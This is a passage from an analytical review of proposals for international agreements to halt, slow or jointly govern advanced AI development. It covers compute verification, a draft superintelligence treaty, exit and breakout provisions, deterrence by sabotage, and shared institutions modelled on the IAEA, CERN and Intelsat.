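Koopmanschap and Barten want verification to work, but their work provides some of the best evidence for Dasdan's view that it is impossible. They conclude that finding hidden data centres is the task most likely to become unmanageable as the compute needed for a violation falls. If states cannot find these data centres, they will monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show".

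But they also think other parts of the system would hold up better. Chip production is unlikely to spread to many more companies in the next few years, and inspectors can monitor declared chips one by one, however low the limit is. If states tracked every new chip, a hidden stock could not grow, although better algorithms would make the chips already in it more useful.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where verification would require militaries to expose sensitive equipment. They reject the common belief that digital activities are harder to verify than physical ones, since the internet already depends on cryptographic checks that work worldwide, but cryptography cannot reveal an undeclared computer. Their stronger argument is that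 they reached their conclusions under pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvements in algorithms and the ability to train large models across many small sites.

Another reply is that no single method has to be reliable. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of checks: security features in chips, devices on network cables, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each had only a 20 per cent chance of exposing a violation and all six were fully independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 74 per cent. In practice, they could fail together. A small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower schemes, interviews and some intelligence work at once, and an undeclared site would have no inspectors' devices in it.

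The optimistic assessments are not fully independent either. Miles Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report and the paper by Baker and colleagues, and Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford report and led the draft treaty. Their proposals will be more persuasive if they withstand attempts by hostile engineers to defeat them. A government that wanted an agreement before such tests would have to rely mainly on chip records, satellites, inspections and informants, and accept more doubt about small or well-hidden projects.

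## What would an agreement to halt or slow AI development contain?

States would have to check different things depending on what they had promised. A permanent ban would rule out certain kinds of AI, as Anthony Aguirre has proposed for some levels of capability. A conditional halt would stop development until the parties agreed that it was safe to continue. A managed pace would let development go on, but slowly enough for safety research to keep up.

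### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed text is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. It proposes a halt that could last for decades. The conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), a scientific consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

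The United States and China would form an executive council that could later admit other powers. Every positive decision would need the consent of all members. A technical body would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its director could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The rules for training a new model would depend on the number of calculations involved:

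| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. People could keep using those models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the computation used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They set the limit below the level of leading models in 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms.

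The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require every group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they were. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The timetable looks too short. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. A state could use the delay to hide chips.

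Monitoring would begin at chip factories, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could buy chips from each other fairly easily, but they would need the council's consent to buy the machines that make chips, because a country might otherwise join, build up its own industry and leave. Taiwan, the main producer, is an awkward case because few governments recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

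Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, though they could still rent monitored computing power. If they tried to build superintelligence, they would face sanctions and possibly force. Members would therefore be enforcing a rule on states that had never accepted it. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

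The draft also restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allows training across many scattered sites, or produces better AI chips. Some of this research would be prohibited, and members could not fund, publish or teach it. Applied work such as drug discovery could continue as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities. One precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it. Another is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous genetic experiments. Neither is a close match, because knowledge of how to build advanced AI is already spread across many private companies.

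There is not yet enough political support for such a treaty, so the draft sketches a path towards it in four stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other in advance about large training runs, and exchange confidential reports every year on their most consequential AI systems.
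3. They negotiate limits, test ways to check chip use, and bring in more countries.
4. The treaty takes effect.

Two later stages cover solving the remaining problems and then building superintelligence safely. Earlier arms agreements also developed in small steps, and the first steps would be useful even if the rest never followed. But Scher and colleagues warn that more chips spread around the world with every year of delay, which makes a treaty harder to check. A gradual approach could therefore build trust while making the final agreement less effective.

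### Plan A

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and colleagues think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

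The two governments reach their deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart it in 2040. Developers make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This removes much of the advantage of being first, which the draft treaty tries to remove by stopping everyone. Publishing the research also gives many more actors the knowledge needed to break the deal.

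The two proposals differ mainly on when to stop. The draft treaty aims to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. Plan A allows AI to reach the level of top experts first, so the world could use much more capable systems during the pause. Even with the slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Stopping later makes sense if advanced AI can do much of the remaining safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones may already be too dangerous to trust. Once a dangerous model exists, an agreement must also control how people run it, which is harder to monitor than training. This last argument for stopping early is strong, but it now applies to the draft treaty too. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that running existing models would not obviously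 do much to advance superintelligence. But Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. If existing models can do that research, a treaty that mainly limits training would leave a large gap.

Plan A's pause would also last five years, about three times as long as the agreement could hold in the main example from Gan's model of a pause. If that example is any guide, Plan A would need cheaper monitoring, a limit on chips or some other way to keep cheating slow.

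### Setting a pace

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a government could promise both safety and speed. A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month, and a development deadline sets the latest time each advance may arrive, so that a rival does not overtake. The AI Futures Project has suggested a ceiling of 1 per cent a month for each company, and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that halted.

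Whether both promises can be kept depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In Gan's example, the most advanced model would at first be 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows. A developer that devotes all its computing power to safety needs at least 2.9 months to halve the danger, and it has to halve it almost six times, which takes about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If safety research were half as productive, the safety work would take about 34 months and no policy could keep both promises.

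If safety research is productive enough, a developer could do it first and then follow its original development path. Because computing power would keep growing in the meantime, after a year's delay the developer could repeat that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which it works, this method would cut the chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

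A ceiling of 1 per cent a month can also permit more danger than it seems to. A company that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would have about a 26 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If five companies did this and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 78 per cent. A limit on the combined risk would avoid this, but countries would then have to divide the permitted risk among themselves.

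An agreement that set a ceiling on the danger from AI would need assessors whom both sides trusted to estimate that danger. Nobody can yet measure it, so the ceiling would fix it only on paper. A rule on how companies divide their computing power would be easier to check. The AI Futures Project gives the example of reserving at least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. Such a rule would fix the effort put into safety but leave the level of danger uncertain.

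Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose defining in advance the threshold at which automated AI research would pose severe risks. If research crossed it, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that even this would do more good than harm. Their approach would disrupt little if the danger never appeared, but it depends on recognising in time that the threshold has been crossed.

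Gan's model and the plan by Fist and colleagues mainly concern what one government asks of its own companies. Either could become an international agreement only if a rival government accepted comparable limits. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Dario Amodei wants to pace AI development but considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

### Deciding when to stop holding back

Governments might support the same limit for different reasons. The reasons Finke lists are loss of control over AI, the failure of military deterrence, catastrophic misuse such as engineered pandemics, and economic disruption such as mass unemployment. A government concerned mainly about pandemics might want to lift the limit once laboratories were secure, while one that feared losing control of AI would want to keep the limit in place.

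Past treaties offer little help in deciding when an agreement to halt or slow AI development should end. Finke examined eight sets of agreements, including the main nuclear treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies how the parties would know they had achieved their aim and could end the treaty. Their exit clauses deal mainly with a member that wants to leave early. Several allow this only after "extraordinary events" that threaten a country's supreme interests, though the departing country decides for itself whether such events have occurred.

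An agreement could also omit an exit clause. Under the general law of treaties, a country usually cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke thinks omitting the clause would leave governments too little freedom, and that they might break an agreement they could not lawfully leave.

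Finke judges possible conditions for lifting a limit by four standards: whether they track the danger, whether everyone can tell that they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether similar conditions have worked before. These standards conflict. A fixed date is clear but has nothing to do with safety, and AI companies could spend the waiting period preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge safety better, but governments might not accept its verdict. A condition based on the number of accidents caused by AI would give someone who wanted to keep the limit a reason to cause more.

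Finke proposes imposing the limit immediately and settling the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they committed to cuts under the Montreal Protocol.

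Finke's version is easier to sign but also easier to end, because a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the limits remain until both the United States and China agree to relax them, so the more cautious country can keep both bound. A government that expects to want superintelligence soon will prefer Finke's version, and one that fears it will prefer the draft treaty.

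### Breakout time and notice

If a state leaves or breaks an agreement, the others have to find out, decide what to do and act within its breakout time, which is the time it needs to gain the forbidden capability. A notice period helps them only if the state gives notice, which a state that intends to cheat will not do.

Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require, but suppose it took a training run of 10^27 calculations, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100s would need about four months. If other states took a month to discover the run and another month to respond, they could stop it with two months to spare. A million H100s would finish in 12 days, before other states had discovered the run. Better algorithms would also shorten it. If they cut the necessary computation by two-thirds, 100,000 H100s would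 finish in less than six weeks.

Scher and colleagues considered a safer design in which countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to retain the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of a quick response to make up for the shorter breakout time. Their draft also lets the council limit chip production. Gathering chips in a few known places would make it easier for other states to disable them.

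The draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice of withdrawal and, during that time, to hand over its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. This requirement matters more than the length of the notice period, because a state that complied would be years away from superintelligence when it left the treaty, while one that refused would still be close to it.

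The draft treaty's notice period protects members from a state that leaves. Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement started building a large data centre. The fastest construction of such a centre so far took about four months. If no outsider could build advanced AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw altogether.

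### Who would enforce it?

Trade restrictions, the mildest penalty, would work slowly. AI chips typically last a few years, so losing imports would barely slow a state that already had enough chips to break out in four months. China also has its own growing chip industry.

The draft treaty is weakest against its two main members, the United States and China. Because its council decides by consensus, either country could block a finding that it had broken the rules or a challenge inspection on its own territory. The Soviet Union had similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. Each country could still detect the other's violations through its own intelligence services and the treaty's routine inspections, but it would have to respond without the council.

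The draft allows this under the name "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act alone, normally after trying sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. It must explain its purpose publicly, limit the harm to civilians, seek no territory or change of government, and stop once the threat has gone. Other members promise not to retaliate. A government under attack might not keep that promise, especially if it thought the evidence was false.

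Other penalties could take effect without an attack. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's declared chips, and chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Countries could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Such measures would remove much of the gain from an open breach, but they would not affect hidden chips. A state might also fear that its rival would use a switch for blackmail or that a hacker would trigger it. Finke does not assume that governments will have such technology, and expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

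Plan A includes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side would accept that the other could destroy its computing power. The idea borrows from nuclear deterrence, but the threat may be easier to believe because carrying it out would destroy machines instead of cities.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a similar form of deterrence already exists without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, rivals would sabotage its project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if those failed, possibly by bombing its data centres. Each state would expect this, so none would try. The paper recommends making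 the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Relying on sabotage is attractive because it requires no trust or signed agreement. Sabotage has also worked to some extent before. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But attacking American or Chinese data centres would be much riskier, because both countries could respond with nuclear weapons and Iran could not.

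Critics think deterrence by sabotage would be unstable because states could not agree on when an attack was justified. Suppose a rival's AI project would do a state 20 units of harm if it succeeded, and that stopping it by force would always work but do the state 8 units of harm. The state should attack once it thinks the project is more than 40 per cent likely to succeed. If the rival puts the chance at only 20 per cent, it will expect no attack and carry on. If force worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 80 per cent, and the state might wait until it was too late. A state can usually tell whether it is under nuclear attack, but AI progress has no comparable event.

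Successful sabotage might also gain little time. A state can store copies of a trained model elsewhere, and its researchers will remember what they have learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whom Gan cites, note that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. A developer could spread its chips across protected sites or find a way to train with far fewer of them. Rivals who expected this would have a reason to attack early, while they still could, which is the same first-strike problem that can lead ordinary rivals to war.

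The threat of sabotage may therefore work better as support for a treaty than as a replacement for one. If states declared their sites and agreed on limits, each side would at least know what the other considered a violation. But the declarations would also give an attacker a list of targets, which is one reason a state might refuse to make them.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Limit | Members | Checks | Penalty | End |
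|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Enough political support, built up in stages | Training above 10^24 calculations; research that advances general AI | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, intelligence | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | When the council agrees that it is safe |
| Finke's recommendation | Agreement among states that fear AI as they feared nuclear war | Computation used in training | NATO countries and China | Left to other proposals | Mainly loss of reputation | After five years, or seven if extended |
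| Plan A | American and Chinese deal in 2029 | Pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 | Led by the United States and China | Declared chips, audited data centres, public research | Destruction of computing power | Restart in 2040 |
| Risk ceiling and deadline | AI that can fully automate software engineering | Monthly risk, and 12 months' delay at most | Developers in one country | Outside assessors | Not specified | When AI surpasses top human experts |
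| Threshold pacing | Automated AI research becomes dangerous | The riskiest research | American companies at first | Transparency rules | Incentives instead of a fixed penalty | Not specified |
| Deterrence by sabotage | A rival's attempt to gain dominance | Any project that threatens other powers | No treaty needed | Espionage | Cyberattacks, possibly bombing | None |

### Objections and replies

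A halt would delay medical treatments, economic growth and any other benefits of more advanced AI. Scher and colleagues accept these delays, along with losses for industry and investors. The losses could be large. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing AI, and that governments would never tolerate a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from any other industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, similarly told Semafor that people have to avoid the risks if they want to benefit from the growth. These arguments depend on how large the danger is. Someone who thinks AI has a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction could reasonably reject a halt that might last for decades.

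Another objection is that secret projects would continue. To counter them, the draft treaty combines chip tracking with intelligence, whistleblowers and the threat of force, but Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict how well this would work. If leaders believed that a secret project was about to succeed, they might have to choose between accepting that danger and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. If one side panicked and the halt collapsed, the race that followed could be more hurried than the one before it, particularly if countries had kept adding chips.

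Bans on research are hard to accept for people who value scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues say they dislike them too but see no alternative. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and governments would have to monitor those instead. Sudden advances would be worse, because they might give no warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. This is a good argument that a limit on chips cannot last for decades by itself, but it does not show that a research ban would work, since many past innovations needed few chips.

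A halt might also favour the least scrupulous developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years, so they insist on global enforcement. Slowing down alone can even increase the danger. In one of Gan's examples, a monthly risk ceiling makes the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world, because a less careful rival catches up while AI is at its most dangerous.

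Fist and colleagues want any policy to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. They recommend extending the American lead over China to gain both time for safety and influence in negotiations. A larger lead would make slowing down safer for the United States. But it could also convince China that an agreement would leave it permanently behind, unless the terms gave it a share of what the United States was building.

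## Could a shared international body or project take the place of the race?

An agreement that only limits AI offers little to a state that is behind in the race. A joint institution could also offer that state a say in the rules, access to the technology or a share of the profits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four such bodies: one to assess the science, one to set and monitor standards, one to widen access to AI, and one to do safety research. In the same year, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the literature and sorted its proposals into seven models. Some proposals go further and would have a single international project do all of the most advanced development.

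### Inspectors and certificates

The usual model for an AI inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and OpenAI's leaders called for something like it in 2023. The agency's members, about 180 countries, pay for it roughly according to their national income. A board of 35 governments takes most decisions by simple majority, so no country has a veto. But the board's strongest step is to report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

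An AI agency would also have to start with the hardest cases. Nuclear inspectors mainly visit countries that have renounced the bomb, while the recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect everyone except the two leaders. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but few people thought they would be useful there, and the treaty did not stop anyone from developing them. The naval treaties come closest to a counterexample, but they let each navy keep a large fleet.

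Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive body in 2023. It would certify whole jurisdictions instead of inspecting companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to oversee its civilian AI in line with international standards. Certified countries would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

Aviation works in a similar way. Governments can bar flights from countries whose safety oversight falls below the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has only about 40 members, but Ho and colleagues point out that many other states follow its standards because they think it is in their interest.

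A group of large importers could start certifying AI without waiting for China, and Chinese exporters would then have a reason to want a certificate. But a threat to ban goods that depend on uncertified AI would be less credible against China than against a small country, because the importers would lose goods they need. And once companies use AI to design and make most products, such a ban would stop almost all trade.

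Certification would not cover armed forces. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such schemes are very promising for civilian AI but could not stop a military race. Certification might still slow that race while private companies lead the field, since governments can fine companies or close markets to them much more easily than they can punish each other. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that governments are unlikely to leave AI to companies for long.

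### Sharing in return for restraint

In 2022 Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager used the term "IAEA solution" for a bargain in which the leader of a technology race shares knowledge with rivals that agree not to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Stafford and Trager as finding that formal guarantees to share benefits can persuade some weaker states to drop out of the race.

The race model by Roussel and colleagues can help estimate how much a leader would have to share to persuade a laggard to pause. In one example, the leader pauses while the laggard races. If both paused, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time. The example treats a catastrophe as twice as bad as a safe victory is good. If a safe victory is worth 100, the laggard can expect 12 from pausing and about 21 from racing. Promising the laggard about 10 per cent of whatever the leader wins would make pausing as attractive as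 racing. The leader would also benefit as long as it gave away less than about 42 per cent, because a laggard that races might win or cause a catastrophe.

Sharing knowledge can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose the leader taught the laggard enough to reduce its own chance of winning from 88 to 70 per cent, and asked only for a promise to pause in return. The laggard would then expect a payoff of 30 from pausing but 36 from racing, so it would break the promise, and the leader would do better to race too. The risk of catastrophe would rise to 15 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent when only the laggard raced.

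Even safety research is not always harmless to share. If both states learned how to cut the danger of racing from 15 to 5 per cent, the leader in this example would start racing too, and the total risk would fall only from about 6 to 5 per cent. Hatz reports a related finding by Stafford and colleagues that investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

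The exact figures mean little, since the model treats a pause as perfectly safe. But the general conditions are plausible. Sharing reduces racing if the laggard loses the benefits when it stops cooperating. It encourages racing if the laggard can keep what it has learned and use it to catch up, as India did with its Canadian reactor.

A leader can offer remote use of its AI systems more safely than copies of them, since it can cut off a remote user. Ho and colleagues describe a partnership that could provide such access, modelled partly on Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries. It would use money from governments, companies and donors to buy AI services from leading companies or develop its own. States might have to accept an AI agreement to join. But many countries would need better infrastructure and more trained people to benefit, and a system powerful enough to be a strong incentive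 might also be dangerous if misused.

Remote access would mean much less to China, which has capable AI systems of its own and would probably want a share of the most advanced results. A promise to share them after the race would be hard to believe, because a state with superintelligence might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

Investors could instead acquire their shares beforehand. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a model in which corporations would develop AGI, investors around the world could own part of them, and governments would set the rules and reduce the risk of expropriation. It argues that this would be more practical than a new international project if AGI is close. A Chinese fund that owned part of an American AI company would lose less if that company developed AGI first. But the American government could still freeze the fund's shares, as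 Western governments froze Russian assets in 2022.

### A shared laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has about 25 member states. Each member has one vote on the laboratory's council and pays roughly according to its national income. CERN publishes its results. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a closer precedent for the United States and China because both belong to it, along with the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The European Union pays almost half the cost of building it, and the others pay equal shares, mostly by supplying parts.

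Ho and colleagues suggest an AI Safety Project along these lines. It would have its own chips and engineers, and would study models supplied by leading companies. It would publish what it learned about safety, and could license commercially valuable inventions to its members. Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, with more countries joining later.

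Such a laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need their attention. It would also need access to those systems, and its staff could then copy them. The proposed remedies are joint appointments and strict limits on access. Researchers can run many safety tests remotely, and those who need to examine a model's inner workings could often use an older one.

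Working with China would raise further difficulties. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with Moscow and Beijing. He found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

A safety laboratory would not end the race. A "CERN for AI" that built the most advanced systems could do more, but only if nobody else built them. Unlike CERN, an AI laboratory would have many commercial competitors.

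### One project with no rivals

Emery-Xu and colleagues want governments to reconsider the Acheson-Lilienthal report's idea of international ownership. If an international project had a monopoly on advanced AI, nobody could build the most powerful systems without it. States could create this monopoly by placing the supply of advanced chips under international control, or by pooling so many resources that nobody else could catch up.

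A monopoly would be easier to monitor than a system of limits. Inspectors would not have to work out what a very large training run was for, because any run of that size outside the project would be a violation. But if fairly modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, states would still have to watch smaller developers.

Pooling resources without China could also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States and the European Union might get so far ahead that other great powers would give up. A rival that saw this coming might instead attack while it still could, as Powell's theory of shifting power predicts.

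The same paper compares a monopoly with three alternatives. In one, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the leading states would keep advanced AI, deny it to others and share some of the benefits. This option has the strongest precedent. It is also easier to enforce, because the tenth state to acquire a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first, so cheating matters less. But the leaders could go on racing each other. The arrangement would be safe only if their incentive to take risks faded, as it did for nuclear weapons once each superpower could survive an attack and retaliate.

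Verified limits on every state would address the dangers of development itself, but they would need the most intrusive inspections. They might also keep rivals evenly matched, leaving several close to a breakthrough if the agreement collapsed. The remaining possibility is that one state comes to dominate AI without anyone's consent. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which of the negotiated options is most feasible.

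### The Intelsat model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers a precedent that gives the United States more control. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested in the system and paid to use it. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to its technical information.

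Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent, so the Americans had to win some European support. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it.

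Intelsat's members negotiated their first agreement in about two years, partly by leaving difficult questions to a later one. The second agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took effect in 1973, four years after the satellites began covering the whole world.

Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state may choose to share control of a valuable technology. But the United States did so partly to win a competition with the Soviet Union, which set up a rival system in 1971. That system stayed small, and Intelsat's members had no need to stop it, because it did not threaten their survival. Members of a similar project to build superintelligence could not ignore a Chinese rival in the same way, because it could threaten their survival.

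Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes adapting the model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need the project's permission for any other training run above 10^27 calculations, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

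The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because it would give the project a large enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. This is risky, because the acceleration would come first and the members might never agree to slow down.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10 per cent, and new members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would have no vote. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the founders' 67 per cent would be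 just enough to reach two-thirds without anyone else's support.

China could buy shares but could not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. If China stayed out but stopped training the most advanced models, it would receive restricted access to the project's AI, a small share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. China would have little power to enforce that promise. If it stayed out and kept training the most advanced models, members would exclude it from AI-related trade. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

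The table compares the proposals. Where they leave details open, it gives the rules of the institution they would copy.

| Body | Members | Votes | Funding | Control of the results | Start with the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the IAEA | Nearly all states | Board of 35, mostly by simple majority | Contributions based on national income | Developers keep their AI | Both would have to accept inspections |
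| Certification, like ICAO | States that meet the standards | One per state, with an elected council | Contributions from states | Developers keep their AI | Large importers could begin without China |
| Access partnership, like Gavi | Governments, companies and donors | Shared board | Mostly donations | The partnership decides who gets access | American companies could supply it; China would gain less |
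| Safety laboratory, like CERN | States, possibly with companies | One per state | Contributions based on national income | Safety findings for all; licences for members | United States and Britain first, others later |
| International monopoly | Ideally all states | Undecided; great powers might each have a veto | Undecided | The project | Both would have to give up their leading projects |
| AGI project, like Intelsat | Nine founders, then others | 52 per cent American | Investment in proportion to shares | The project owns its models | United States and allies first; China could buy shares |

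### Speed, control and theft

International projects can be very slow. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor about ten years later, but they now expect research to begin in 2034. Standards bodies can also be too slow for AI, since a leading model can be out of date within a year. Ho and colleagues suggest faster expert panels and smaller groups of states for urgent risks. Forethought recommends interim agreements like Intelsat's, but acknowledges that those talks went quickly partly because Europe had little bargaining power. The Intelsat talks are therefore a poor guide to negotiations with China.

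A leading state might also seize the project. Half of the data centres in Forethought's plan would be in the United States. To guard against an American takeover, leaders of every founding country would have switches that could disable the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and divide each one among the founders, so that unlocking it would require the consent of two-thirds of them. This would protect stored models better than models in use, because a data centre normally needs the complete model to run it. The host country might copy a running model before the other founders reacted.

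Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss digital keys that would let the United States and China each veto a training run by an international monopoly. The keys would work only if rivals could inspect the technology closely enough to trust it, and that openness could also help someone sabotage it. A simpler safeguard would be to build the monopoly's data centres where any major power could destroy them.

A single project would be an obvious target for thieves, and Forethought notes that involving more countries could make its secrets harder to protect. But thieves would have several targets if there were several leading companies. If each of five companies had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its best model, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them did. Theft would be less likely with a single project if its chance of losing its model was below 41 per cent, though a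 theft might do more harm if the project was far ahead of everyone else.

The most basic difficulty is that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. A state that sees little danger has no reason to give up its own projects or pay for a joint one. Ho and colleagues propose a scientific commission modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the UN has since created a panel with a similar purpose. For one recent report, the climate panel's 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers. There is much less research on the dangers of advanced AI, which makes it easier for governments to appoint experts who share their views.

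According to the British research institute Chatham House, the race between the United States and China is preventing institutions for managing shared risks from emerging. Better evidence of danger might change this, but by the time it arrived, one country might be too confident of victory to share control. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states are more willing to accept limits while they are unsure who will win.

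## What have governments agreed on AI so far?

Governments have not yet agreed to limit how capable an AI system may be or how fast anyone may build one. They have made many weaker arrangements, which differ in whether they bind states, limit anything, provide for compliance checks, and include both the United States and China.

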